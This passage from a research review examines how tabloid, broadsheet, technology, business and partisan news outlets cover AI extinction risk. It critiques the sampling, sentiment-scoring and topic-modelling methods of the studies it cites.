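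Her scores are at best a rough ranking. Words about knowledge, which include "know" and "news", score about 11 on the same scale, which would make them some 2,000 times as common as in ordinary British writing, and that is impossible. She describes the collection as covering 2022 and 2023 but quotes *Mail* articles from 2017 and 2019. The collection also has nothing from *The Times* or *The Daily Telegraph*, so its broadsheet half lacks a right-leaning paper.

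Kochetova says that tabloids tend towards exaggerated claims. Her evidence is a handful of examples, including a *Mail* report from January 2023 that advanced AI could "kill everyone". But the *Mail* was reporting what MPs had been told, and she also quotes a *Guardian* article about a study warning that AI could "wipe out entire civilisations". In a passage about broadsheets, she says that 85% of texts give a negative picture of AI, but she doesn't give the matching figure for tabloids needed to test her claim.

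### The people quoted

Brennen's later work on British news, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, goes beyond word counts and describes how news outlets shape expectations of AI through their choice of sources and their comparisons. The evidence on both is qualitative, so it can show which people and images appeared in the British press but not how often each kind of paper used them.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed about 200 British newspaper articles from 2007 to June 2023 that contained the phrase "existential risk" and mentioned AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appeared throughout. The astronomer Martin Rees became prominent in 2012, when he helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and Musk followed within a few years. In 2023 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had just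 left Google, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, joined them.

Not all of these people expected the worst. Rees told *The Sunday Telegraph* in 2022 that human stupidity was more likely to hurt us than artificial intelligence. In June 2023 *The Independent* published his view that AI posed a "pandemic-scale threat" but wouldn't end humanity. In 2015 the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt worried more about simple programs running at enormous scale, and Nerlich describes him as a lone voice in an increasingly alarmist debate. Almost all the articles she quotes come from broadsheets, so her survey is a better guide to the sources broadsheets use than to those tabloids use.

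Horváthová read five articles closely, only one of them from a tabloid. That article, a *Daily Mail* feature of about 2,000 words from March 2023, ran under a headline about whether AI could destroy humanity. It cited Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, used words such as "sinister" and "monstrous", and ended by suggesting that developers should abandon AI altogether. *The Independent*'s 439-word report on the extinction statement was much plainer. It relied on similar people, including Altman, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Horváthová says it did not question their motives.

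The tabloid used more frightening language, but the broadsheet was no more sceptical of its sources. Only one of the five articles, an opinion piece by the novelist Stephen Marche in *The Guardian*, seriously questioned why technology leaders were giving these warnings. Marche called the fear of extinction a distraction and argued that such talk works as advertising for AI companies. All five articles mentioned people or institutions linked to effective altruism, but none named the movement, which supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint about missing background.

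Horváthová found that the articles contained little about how AI might cause extinction. They typically quoted an influential person and then moved on to another subject, such as competition with China or, in the Scottish paper *The Herald*, the local economy. This criticism applies to the broadsheets as well as the tabloids. Horváthová is open about her left-wing politics and her opposition to coverage of distant AI futures. Five articles are also too few to show what either kind of paper normally does.

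The *Daily Star* shows that a tabloid can quote the same experts as the broadsheets in a different tone. In April 2023, the Daily Star's *Superbrainy AI bots ‘spell destruction’* (2023) reported a warning from Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. The headline is comic, but broadsheets also quote Tegmark regularly. In January 2026, the Daily Star (2026) reported that David Dalrymple, a leading figure at the government's scientific research agency, thought people should worry about AI's growing capability.

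Tabloid and broadsheet headlines were sometimes hard to tell apart. On 31 May 2023 the *Daily Express* covered the extinction statement under the headline "Treat AI as threat to the human race" (Martin, 2023). The story opened with the risk of human extinction and then quoted the statement. *The Independent*'s headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn".

### Terminators and bombs

Some tabloids nicknamed the Cambridge centre "Terminator studies", according to Nerlich. But tabloid stories that refer to the *Terminator* films don't always warn of extinction. In the Daily Express' *Are Killer Robots a threat?* (2018), listed in the University of Manchester's record of press coverage, a robotics expert put Terminator-style machines about 20 years away and said a different danger was more pressing.

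The *Daily Star* provided an even clearer example in February 2025, when its front page paired a picture of a killer robot with the headline "Bots batter boffs". A columnist for a socialist magazine, in a piece also called *Bots batter boffs*, described the newspaper story as being about a fall of roughly 30% in software development jobs over five years and programmers' fear of redundancy. Counting pictures of killer robots as coverage of extinction risk would wrongly include this story.

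The *Daily Star* has also treated extinction as a joke. Its article *Talking out of yer chatbotty* (2023) reported on a gathering of humanoid robots in Switzerland, where the machines "played down fears" that AI would wipe out humanity. The article is about extinction risk, but its tone could make the danger seem sillier to readers.

Broadsheets also refer to science fiction. In 2014 Hawking, Tegmark and two colleagues used the release of the film *Transcendence* to warn readers of *The Independent* against dismissing highly intelligent machines. Marche's *Guardian* piece attacking doom-mongering mentioned both *Terminator 2* and *Star Trek*, and it contains the only explicit *Terminator* reference Horváthová found in the five articles she read closely. Kochetova notes, though, that the *Mail* alluded in 2022 to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

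Broadsheets also printed comparisons at least as frightening as a film robot. *The Guardian* quoted Bostrom's remark that people facing an explosion in machine intelligence are like "small children playing with a bomb". The *Financial Times* recalled Musk's description of AI research as "summoning the demon". Nerlich finds the bomb metaphor especially prominent and questions whether it is the right one. Both a bomb and a Terminator imply that AI could kill readers, but a bomb sounds more serious, which may be why people accuse tabloids of sensationalism more readily than broadsheets.

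### The Bletchley Park summit

Papers are easier to compare when they cover the same event. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for governments, leading AI companies, civil society and academics (UK government, *AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Days earlier, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had given a speech that the free tabloid *Metro* called a "doom-laden warning" of extinction. *Metro* also reported his assurance that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, according to Tomorrow's Papers, a website that summarises British front pages.

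The *Daily Mail* led on the summit on 2 November, while *The Times* led on British citizens leaving Gaza. Strathspey Herald's *What the papers say* reports that the *Mail*'s story focused on a "chilling" warning from Musk. The *Mail* quoted him as calling AI "one of the biggest threats" to humanity. According to Tomorrow's Papers, it also reported the opposite view from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who thought people had "overstated" the risk.

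*The Times* put the summit on its front page on 3 November. By then the *Mail* had moved on to serialising a political book by the former minister Nadine Dorries. According to the BBC's *Newspaper headlines*, *The Times* highlighted Musk's claim that AI would remove the need for all jobs. *The Daily Telegraph* also highlighted the claim, which Musk made in an interview with Sunak just after the prime minister announced a deal for governments and spy agencies to vet new AI models.

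Both papers built their front pages around Musk, but the *Mail* chose his warning about humanity and *The Times* chose his prediction about work, so the tabloid was the more apocalyptic of the two. The summary of the *Mail*'s front page also includes a prominent doubter, while the BBC's account of *The Times* mentions only Musk and Sunak. The summaries don't show how much room either paper gave to sceptics on its inside pages.

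The timing complicates the comparison, because Musk's interview with Sunak took place after the *Mail* went to press with its summit story. Clegg was also an unusual doubter, since his company was building AI and had reasons to play down its dangers. On another occasion, according to Tomorrow's Papers, *The Times* quoted a sceptic with no such interest on its front page. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist, argued that talk of existential risk distracts from more pressing problems such as the erosion of democracy.

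Tabloids sometimes print doubts about rogue AI too. A few days before the extinction statement, Daily Star's *Humans are evil not AI* (2023) reported the view of Kamales Lardi, who thought malicious people could do more harm than rogue robots. The article also mentioned "killer bots". Nobody has measured whether tabloids print such doubts less often than broadsheets.

### A direct test

Researchers have statistically tested the difference between tabloids and broadsheets on another subject, teenagers' use of social media. *The representation of adolescent social media use* classified 307 British newspaper headlines as negative, neutral or positive. Tabloids had more negative headlines than broadsheets. The association was modest (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) but very unlikely to be due to chance.

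Right-leaning papers were also more negative than left-leaning ones. This association was slightly stronger, at 0.32, so political leaning may explain some of the apparent tabloid effect.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared tabloid and broadsheet coverage of AI. The AI anxiety index in *An Alien in the Newsroom* compares national papers with regional ones instead. A good test would code extinction risk separately from job losses and scams, and would cover the months after 30 May 2023. It would also compare papers with similar politics, the *Mail* with *The Daily Telegraph* and the *Mirror* with *The Guardian*.

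## Technology and business press

Nobody has counted how often the technology press reports extinction risk, so it is not yet known whether specialist outlets cover it less than general newspapers do. There is better evidence on AI news as a whole. Technology sites are mostly positive about AI, and before ChatGPT *The Wall Street Journal* was more favourable to it than *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post*. The *Journal* now writes about AI's dangers far more often than it did ten years ago, but this coverage seems to be mostly about security, misuse, public policy and jobs.

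### Ten technology sites

Jain and Ranganathan (2025), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media*, collected 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by CNET, Computerworld, Engadget, Gizmodo, Hackaday, IEEE Spectrum, Mashable, TechCrunch, *The Verge* and *Wired*. The articles cover AI news of every kind, and TechCrunch, which specialises in start-ups and their funding, published the most.

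Jain and Ranganathan started from a list of 50 websites and kept those with at least 500,000 followers, a dedicated AI page and text that their software could collect. They took articles from these AI pages instead of searching for words such as "artificial intelligence". This keeps out articles that mention AI only in passing, but it makes the sample depend on how each site files its stories. If *The Verge* had filed a report on the extinction statement under policy instead of AI, the study would have missed it. *MIT Technology Review*, *Ars Technica* and *The Information*, which all report on AI in depth, did not meet these criteria.

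Jain and Ranganathan divided the articles into three periods, splitting them at January 2016 and November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, because output jumped at both points. The first period has 824 articles, the second 12,851 and the third 8,555. The third period lasted less than two years, so its monthly average was more than 400 articles, up from about 155 in the second.

A language model measured tone by estimating the shares of negative, neutral and positive language in each text. It can read only a few hundred words at a time, so longer articles were cut into pieces and their results averaged. Neutral language had the largest share overall, and positive language generally outweighed negative. Gizmodo was more negative than positive, while TechCrunch and Hackaday, a site for people who build their own electronics, were strongly positive.

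Articles with more positive language usually had less negative language (correlation −0.80). After November 2022, however, the average shares of positive and negative language both rose, so the neutral share must have fallen. The technology press became more emotional about AI, but not necessarily more alarmed. Jain and Ranganathan see possible polarisation, but averages can't show whether the sites split into enthusiasts and critics or individual articles began to mix excitement with worry.

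The monthly averages don't follow the extinction story closely. Positive and negative language were about equal in January 2023, but by April the coverage was mostly positive, even though the pause letter had appeared a month earlier. The positive share reached 67% in April 2024, but by July more than half of the language was negative. These swings look surprisingly large given that neutral language had the largest share overall. Jain and Ranganathan don't connect them to particular events.

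### Tweets, and nothing to compare with

The sentiment model's developers trained it on about 58 million tweets. People usually tweet their own feelings, while reporters mostly pass on what others think. The model would probably rate a sentence such as "Hinton fears AI could wipe out humanity" as negative whether the article supported the fear or disputed it. It could rate a calm, technical account of how an AI system might escape human control as neutral, even though that is the kind of coverage that matters here.

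Jain and Ranganathan checked samples of their collected text against the original web pages, but they report no similar check of the sentiment scores against human readings. Comparisons of the scores over time are more reliable than the scores themselves, because a model that makes the same errors every year will still detect a change. But these comparisons assume that the mix of stories stayed the same, and it changed after ChatGPT's release.

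The bigger problem, which Jain and Ranganathan acknowledge, is that their study lacks general newspapers. Mostly positive language may be typical of all AI news, since Sanguinetti and Palomo found more positive than negative headlines in general newspapers too. The rise in negative language is not peculiar to technology sites either. Ryazanov and colleagues found a shift towards warnings on popular news sites after ChatGPT's release, with writers increasingly mentioning "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were.

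Between January 2010 and May 2021, *Wired* and Gizmodo wrote about AI slightly more favourably than *The New York Times* and *The Guardian*. On an automated tone score, where higher means more favourable, Gizmodo averaged 0.32, *Wired* 0.08, *The Guardian* −0.02 and the *Times* −0.15. Scores within each outlet typically varied by about a full point, far more than the averages differed between outlets. The two newspapers lean left, so politics could explain part of the gap.

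Gizmodo was the most favourable of those four outlets, yet Jain and Ranganathan found its coverage more negative than positive. Its coverage may have become more negative after 2021, or the two tools may rate the same coverage differently. These results are too inconsistent to support a general claim about the technology press.

### Why no extinction topic appears

Jain and Ranganathan also studied which topics technology sites cover. They used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each article as a mixture of these groups. They then gave each group a topic name, such as "investment" for one that included "startup", "investor" and "funding". They counted an article as being about a topic if the topic made up at least a quarter of it.

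The study found 12 topics in the first period and 14 in each of the others. Machine learning was common throughout. Business and investment was among the most frequent topics between 2016 and 2022 and became the most frequent after ChatGPT's release, when governance and regulation also gained prominence. About 45% of articles in the last period mentioned OpenAI and about 40% mentioned ChatGPT.

The topics did not include extinction risk or loss of human control. Jain and Ranganathan suggest that the growth of the governance topic may reflect concern about controlling AI. That is possible, but stories about copyright law or facial recognition would fit the topic just as well as stories about a treaty to prevent human extinction. Articles on governance also had the steepest rise in negative language. They read this as a possible sign of a negative response in the media, though the writers could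 have been unhappy about AI, about the laws or about the lack of laws.

The absence of an extinction topic is weak evidence that technology sites ignored the subject. If 100 of the 8,555 articles published after ChatGPT's release had been entirely about extinction, they would have made up 1.2% of the total, probably too few to form one of only 14 topics. LDA would have spread their words among larger topics, such as governance or language models.

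A topic called "future/philosophy", which seems the most likely to include stories about catastrophic AI risk, appeared only in the first period. Jain and Ranganathan think that it later became too niche, or that it appeared in the first place only because there were so few articles. Coverage of the subject could have grown in absolute terms and still disappeared as a topic because everything else grew faster, so its disappearance doesn't show that technology journalists lost interest in AI's distant future just as general newspapers discovered it.

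It is doubtful that ChatGPT caused all the changes that Jain and Ranganathan attribute to it. They trained a separate LDA model for each period, so the definition of every topic changed in November 2022. That could explain why negative language about business and machine learning jumped by nearly 10% at the same time. They also credit ChatGPT with more than tripling the popularity of the "natural language" topic between January and November 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so most of that growth must have had another cause.

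### Business newspapers and general ones

The evidence on business media comes mostly from newspapers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Press*, Vergeer (2020) studied AI coverage in all Dutch newspapers from 2000 to 2018 and found that different types of paper favoured different topics. Religious newspapers published less about AI, although subjects such as consciousness and the singularity (the idea of runaway machine intelligence) have religious connotations. Vergeer also found that the overall tone stayed balanced between positive and negative, but favourable articles in one type of paper could have offset critical articles in another.

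Vicsek and colleagues compared AI news in one business newspaper and two general ones from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits dominated in 58% of articles in *The Wall Street Journal*, compared with 38% in *The New York Times* and 29% in *The Washington Post*. The *Journal* also wrote about AI more often, publishing 100 of the 208 articles. It stressed economic benefits much more than the other two and mentioned most kinds of harm in a small proportion of its articles.

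Although its tone was favourable, the *Journal* used no more grandiose language about AI than the other two newspapers, and some of its articles criticised the industry's exaggerations. One, by the columnist Christopher Mims, argued that artificial intelligence isn't intelligent. The *Journal* was optimistic mainly about products that already existed. A newspaper that treats AI as useful but limited software has little reason to discuss whether AI will kill everyone. However, all three newspapers mentioned threats to humanity's existence so rarely that the study can't show whether the *Journal* neglected them.

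The *Journal* is further to the right than the other two, so differences in their coverage may partly reflect politics. The business titles in Allaham and colleagues' "Right-Center" group pose the same problem.

In a count of British articles mentioning extinction risk, Horváthová found fewer in the *Financial Times* than in *The Times* or *The Guardian*, but did not adjust for how much each paper wrote about AI. The *Financial Times* also published Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" in those months, so its readers could still encounter the warning despite the paper's low count.

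### Ten years of AI risk in the *Journal*

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) examined 387,051 articles published by *The Wall Street Journal* from January 2016 to December 2025. Of these, 7,787 contained at least one term from a list about AI and at least one from a list about risk. Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022.

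By that measure, about one *Journal* article in 13 now concerns AI risk. But the measure is broad, since an article needs only one term from each list. A report on a bank's earnings could qualify if it mentioned an AI product in one paragraph and a listed danger in another. The 25-fold increase also partly reflects the spread of AI through business. As more companies use AI, more articles about them will mention it, whether or not reporters have become more worried.

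Shen then sorted the coverage by type of risk, which brings it closer to the question of extinction:

1. LDA identified 18 recurring subjects in the articles. Shen kept the 14 that were clearly about AI risk, after reading the main articles for each and getting a second assessment from a language model.
2. Software compared the 14 subjects with the 24 subdivisions of the MIT AI Risk Repository and matched them by similarity of meaning.
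3. Shen combined the subdivisions into the catalogue's seven domains and calculated how much coverage each received per day.

Only four domains had a usable daily measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors and misuse, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. There was no usable measure for safety, which includes rogue AI, or for human–computer interaction or discrimination.

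The missing safety domain is better evidence that catastrophic risk is not one of the *Journal*'s main recurring subjects than that the newspaper ignores it. The domain also includes ordinary unreliable software, which the *Journal* does cover, as the articles on AI's exaggerated abilities in Vicsek and colleagues' sample show. If the method can miss a subject as common as AI that doesn't work properly, it could easily miss extinction.

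The domain names can also be misleading. Shen read the articles behind the largest peaks in the "misinformation" measure and found that they were mainly about AI policy. They covered the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Warnings of extinction influenced some of the debate about these policies, so a story that quoted such a warning could have been counted under misinformation. The *Journal* may therefore report catastrophic risk mostly within stories about governments and companies, where a count by domain can't detect it.

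Nobody appears to have published a similar long-run count for Bloomberg, CNBC, *Forbes* or the *Financial Times*, and the *Journal* is a poor substitute for them. *Forbes* and CNBC also write for investors, but *Forbes* is a magazine and CNBC is a television channel with a website, and neither mixes financial news and general reporting the way the *Journal* does.

### Reviews, traffic and access

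The best evidence on how technology journalists work comes from interviews with journalists and editors in Britain, which Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020) report in *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*. They analysed the answers with the "hierarchy of influences", a model that explains news by pressures at several levels, from a reporter's own beliefs and a newsroom's routines to outside companies and society at large. People increasingly expect technology journalists to act as watchdogs, but the researchers found that the journalists' work "remains interlaced with the technology industry" in ways that may weaken critical and independent reporting.

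The interviews predate ChatGPT and concern technology journalism in general, so applying them to coverage of extinction risk takes some guesswork. Not all of the pressures push coverage in the same direction.

Product reviews probably reduce the share of a technology site's coverage that deals with human extinction, because reviewers judge whether a phone or a chatbot is worth the money and have little reason to discuss extinction. But a site that publishes hundreds of reviews could still run as many extinction stories as a newspaper.

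Traffic targets could have the opposite effect. If the large readerships of Hogarth's essay and *The Guardian*'s worst-case piece are typical, an editor who needs clicks has a reason to publish more about extinction.

The effect of access to companies is harder to predict. A reporter who depends on a company for interviews and early access to products may hesitate to criticize it, which would normally mean gentler coverage of AI. But since the extinction statement, a reporter who repeats what executives say would pass on their fears as well as their sales pitches.

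No study has directly tested any of these explanations on extinction coverage. Vicsek and colleagues come closest by comparing the people quoted in articles with the articles' tone, but they cover all AI news in three American newspapers. An article can appear in more than one row of the table because many quote several kinds of people.

| People quoted | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
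|---|---|---|---|
| Current company or business figures | 155 | 51% | 30% |
| Experts outside companies | 134 | 43% | 34% |
| Former company employees | 32 | 31% | 56% |
| Politicians and officials | 35 | 14% | 63% |
| Activists | 8 | 13% | 88% |

The pattern fits the idea that reliance on the industry softens coverage but doesn't prove it, because a story's subject may determine both its sources and its tone. A reporter writing about a new product will call the company, and one writing about a scandal will look for former employees.

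The choice of sources also doesn't fully explain why newspapers differ. Vicsek and colleagues separately examined articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. In *The New York Times*, 38% of these articles emphasised drawbacks, because the journalists added criticisms of their own. In *The Wall Street Journal*, only 7% did. There were only 52 such articles across the three newspapers, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap that large suggests that newsroom habits matter as well as access to sources.

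Business framing also appears outside the business press. Nielsen cites a Canadian report that found the country's news media covered AI more as business news than as science and technology, with very few critical voices. If general newspapers treat AI as a business story, their coverage may differ less from that of specialist titles than one might expect.

The last proposed cause is that business media write for investors, and Shen's results suggest what those readers might want. Stocks that had moved most closely with unexpected rises in the "misinformation" measure earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that had moved least closely, after adjustment for standard explanations of returns. Coverage of the other three domains had no reliable effect. Policy news dominated the peaks in the misinformation measure, so Shen interprets the result as a sign that investors care about how clear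 the rules on AI are.

Investors have little use for a forecast of human extinction, because no investment would pay out afterwards. But a famous scientist's warning might lead to new laws, which could soon affect share prices. A business newspaper might therefore report the warning prominently but write mostly about its effect on regulation. This would plausibly explain why business coverage would differ more in framing than in volume, though Shen studied share prices, not editors' decisions.

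## Which AI dangers left- and right-leaning outlets report

When right-leaning outlets write about the harms of AI, they seem to mention human extinction slightly more often than left-leaning outlets do. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the outlets compared also differ in ways other than politics. The evidence is stronger that the two sides emphasize different harms. American right-wing sites write more than left-wing ones about misuse of AI and about unfair treatment, often of conservatives. They write less about jobs, inequality and the environment.

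Most of this evidence comes from two 2025 studies by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, both covering January 2022 to October 2024. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* compares 27 countries and has a separate category for existential risk. The other study covers American outlets in more detail, but it uses the MIT catalogue of AI risks, which doesn't separate extinction from other risks.

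### Extinction in the 27-country study

Existential risks appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-rated outlets and 6.8% of articles from left-rated ones. The share across all outlets was 7.2%, which put existential risk fifth among six broad groups of harm, ahead of only environmental damage. Among right-rated outlets in Oceania the share was 23.1%, but that figure is based on very few articles.

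All these figures are shares of articles that report at least one harm of AI. They don't show how often each side mentions extinction across all its AI coverage, which could differ. If, for example, 40% of AI articles in right-rated outlets and 54% in left-rated ones reported a harm, extinction would come up in about 3.6% of all AI articles on the right and 3.7% on the left, leaving almost no gap.

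In *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere found left-leaning outlets more averse to AI than conservative ones, so left-leaning outlets may well write about harm more often. The gap as a share of all AI news is therefore probably smaller than 2.3 points, and left-leaning outlets could even be ahead.

The overall figures also do not separate political differences from geographic ones. European articles about harm mentioned existential risk more often than North American ones, also by 2.3 points. A right-rated group with a larger share of European articles would have a higher percentage even if politics made no difference.

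### Whether the gap could be chance

A gap of 2.3 points can easily arise by chance in small groups. Applying the 27-country percentages to the American study's groups, about 463 articles from right-rated outlets and 978 from left-rated ones, gives only a rough idea of how much data is needed to tell such a gap from chance, because the 27-country study's own groups will have different sizes.

1. For the right-rated group, the variance of the percentage is 0.091 × 0.909 ÷ 463, or about 0.000179.
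2. For the left-rated group, it is 0.068 × 0.932 ÷ 978, or about 0.000065.
3. The two add up to about 0.000243. The square root of that, about 0.0156, is the standard error of the gap, or 1.56 percentage points.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 3.1 points, on each side of the gap. It therefore runs from about −0.8 to 5.4 points.

The interval includes zero, so with groups of this size, the result is consistent with no difference, but also with a gap of more than five points. In the right-rated group, 2.3 points is about 11 articles, which a single columnist could easily write in almost three years.

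If the percentages stayed the same, groups of roughly 820 and 1,730 articles would be enough to move the whole interval above zero, and a study of 27 countries may have that many. But the calculation treats every article as an independent draw. Articles on one site share editors, writers and favourite subjects, so a hundred articles from one site contain less information than a hundred from different sites.

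Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of articles per site and *ρ* measures how similar articles from the same site are. In the American study, five sites supply about 430 of the right-rated articles, or 86 each on average. Even if *ρ* were 0.01, the variance for the right-rated group would grow by about 85%, and the interval would widen to between −1.6 and 6.2 points. A similar correction for the left-rated group would widen it further.

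### What counted as an existential threat

The 27-country study used a language model to sort the harms, and its printed prompt oddly defines "existential threats" as risks to do with unequal access to AI. The prompt printed in the extended version of the American paper by Allaham and colleagues has the same problem. In that prompt, the definition of "existential threats" nearly repeats the entry just above it, for "ethical impact", so somebody probably pasted the wrong text. Allaham and colleagues say they sorted harms by the MIT catalogue, but their printed prompt lists 32 different categories and seems to be left over from earlier work.

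A comparison with human coding suggests that the model didn't follow the printed definition, under which the 9.1% and 6.8% would measure stories about fairness. In a test with 38 cases of existential threats, the model found about 36 (a recall of 0.95). About 12 of the harms it labelled existential, or a quarter, belonged in other categories (a precision of 0.75). A model looking for unequal access would be unlikely to agree this well with people looking for threats to humanity. This reasoning fails if the human coders used the same mistaken definition, but they would probably have noticed that it didn't match the category's name.

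The model overcounted existential harms by roughly a quarter, labelling about 48 where the coders found 38. If it overcounted at the same rate across all outlets, the true figures would be nearer 7.2% for right-rated outlets and 5.4% for left-rated ones, a gap of 1.8 points. This correction is rough because the test was based on individual harms, while the published percentages are shares of articles.

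The errors might also be more common for right-rated outlets. A language model could misclassify a column warning that woke chatbots will destroy Western civilisation as a warning about human extinction. Such errors would inflate only the right-rated figure. Nothing shows that this happened, but the gap is so small that a few of them could account for it.

The existential category is also narrower than catastrophic AI risk. Under the printed instructions, each harm gets only one category, and weapons development belongs under "violence & extremism". A story about terrorists using AI to design a plague might therefore not be counted as existential, even though the plague could kill millions of people.

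### Harms in American outlets

The American study compares left- and right-leaning outlets on AI risks in general. Allaham and colleagues searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 40 terms such as "ChatGPT", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They drew 31 from *The New York Times*'s AI coverage and nine from articles in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. After they removed press-release sites and news aggregators, 178,172 links remained across six countries. They could download only 31,252 of the articles because the rest had disappeared or were behind a paywall or sign-up page.

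The language model GPT-4o first picked out articles that described any effect of AI, then summarised each harm in one sentence and assigned it to one of the MIT domains. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 articles. American sites published 7,983 of these articles, with an average of three harms each.

The researchers judged GPT-4o's summaries satisfactory for 48 of 50 articles. They also sorted 300 harms by hand and compared GPT-4o's choices with theirs. GPT-4o averaged 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

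They then used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to sort the American sites into five groups, from Left to Right, and compared them. The table shows only the Left and Right groups. An article counts towards every domain in which it reports a harm, so the columns add up to more than 100%. The intervals use the same simple calculation as above, without the correction for articles from the same site.

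| Type of harm | Right | Left | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 43.1% | 36.2% | +6.9 | 1.5 to 12.3 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 36.1% | 24.9% | +11.2 | 6.1 to 16.3 |
| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% | −0.8 | −5.3 to 3.7 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.7% | 36.7% | −11.0 | −16.0 to −6.0 |

The gaps in discrimination and socioeconomic harm are too large for sampling error to explain. The gap in misuse is less certain, because its interval would barely exclude zero if the variance for the right-rated group were 85% higher, as in the example above.

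On socioeconomic harm, four of the five groups were fairly close together and the Right group was the exception. The "Right-Center" group differed from it most, with 40.2%, compared with 37.7% for "Left-Center" and 35.1% for "Least Biased", so the groups don't form a smooth scale from left to right. Conservative media don't always show low interest in economics either, since Brennen and colleagues found in 2018 that right-leaning British outlets stressed it.

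Misuse and discrimination follow another pattern. The Right group reported both most often, followed by the Left group and then the outlets politically between them. Strongly partisan sites on either side may like stories with a culprit, and stories about biased algorithms or propaganda campaigns have one more often than stories about the slow loss of office jobs.

### Opposite complaints in one category

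The percentages don't show how differently the two sides understood the same harm. Under misuse, both accused their opponents of using AI for propaganda. Right-rated outlets wrote about governments trying to "make AI woke" and AI removing conservative ideas from the internet, and complained that chatbots favoured *The Washington Post*, NPR and PBS as news sources. Left-rated outlets wrote about AI spreading extremist content and helping conspiracy theorists make baseless claims of voter fraud.

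Left- and right-rated outlets differed in the same way in their coverage of discrimination. Right-rated outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT's answers might lean left because it was trained on Wikipedia. They also reported that moderation systems were more likely to flag negative comments about women than the same comments about men.

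Left-rated outlets covered mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour. They also covered the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system matched her to a carjacking suspect.

Allaham and colleagues describe the worry on the right as the alleged suppression of majority voices. A count of articles by domain puts that worry in the same category as Woodruff's arrest, so the higher figure for the right, 36.1% against 24.9%, does not mean that conservative sites cared more about what most researchers call algorithmic discrimination.

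Misinformation was the least divisive of the four. Left- and right-leaning outlets reported it about equally often, and both worried about its effect on elections and democracy. Allaham and colleagues still found politicised language on the subject, as they did on misuse and discrimination.

### Extinction on the right, faulty products on the left

The American study touches on extinction under "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a domain that accounted for 20.1% of American articles. In this domain, right-rated outlets wrote about AI annihilating humankind and the "loss of control over human civilization", while left-rated outlets wrote about systems that don't work properly. One example was the claim that ChatGPT lacks a moral compass and depends on crude guardrails that users can easily break.

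This agrees with the 27-country study but is weaker evidence than a count because the domain covers both rogue machines and unreliable software. Allaham and colleagues describe the contrast and support it with quotations, so it isn't clear how many articles on either side fit it.

Coverage of the safety domain differed across the five groups by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.002). But the statistical test compared all five groups at once and covered the whole domain, so it does not establish that the Left and Right groups differed, either on safety overall or in stories about extinction.

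GPT-4o scored a perfect 1.00 on this domain in the researchers' check, but the check only tested whether it could tell if a harm belonged somewhere in the domain.

The wording of the examples also calls for caution, because some of the phrases Allaham and colleagues quote may be GPT-4o's own. They had the model summarise the harms instead of copying out the original sentences, because a single sentence can lose its context. Model-written wording would be a minor problem in a count of subjects, but it matters more for a claim about politicised language.

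Articles that mention extinction may also be skeptical of it. The instructions covered every harm that AI has caused or may cause, so extinction could be recorded even if an article mentioned it only to ridicule it. One right-rated example refers to "some sort of existential catastrophe", which sounds as if the writer is not fully committed to the idea. Conservative commentators who thought the warnings were a pretext for regulation would have had good reason to mention them.

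Allaham and colleagues found that left-rated outlets also covered catastrophic risks, in a very few articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons. GPT-4o placed these articles under misuse, so part of the contrast in the safety domain could come from how the MIT catalogue divides catastrophic dangers between domains.

The two sides also differed on how people relate to AI. Left-rated outlets worried about over-reliance, such as doctors accepting a system's advice without enough scrutiny, while right-rated outlets wrote more about AI replacing human relationships and deepening loneliness. This resembles the contrast on safety, where left-rated outlets focused on whether a product works and right-rated outlets on what it will do to humanity, but both contrasts are based on a few examples.

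Allaham and colleagues did not find politicised language in the safety domain. A conservative site could warn about extinction without blaming leftists for it. Human extinction does not seem to have become a partisan subject the way "woke AI" had in the period they studied.

### The sites in each group

The differences between the groups may be due as much to the kinds of site in them as to politics. In the extended paper, Allaham and colleagues list the five largest contributors to each group.

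| Group | Five largest sites, with number of articles | Share of group |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Mashable 347, *Slate* 120, Vox 100, *The Daily Beast* 75, *Rolling Stone* 69 | 73% |
| Left-Center | *Business Insider* 523, *The Washington Post* 503, CNBC 458, *Wired* 435, *The New York Times* 366 | 54% |
| Least Biased | Benzinga 248, Channel NewsAsia 123, UPI 53, *The Economist* 26, *Roll Call* 13 | Almost 100% |
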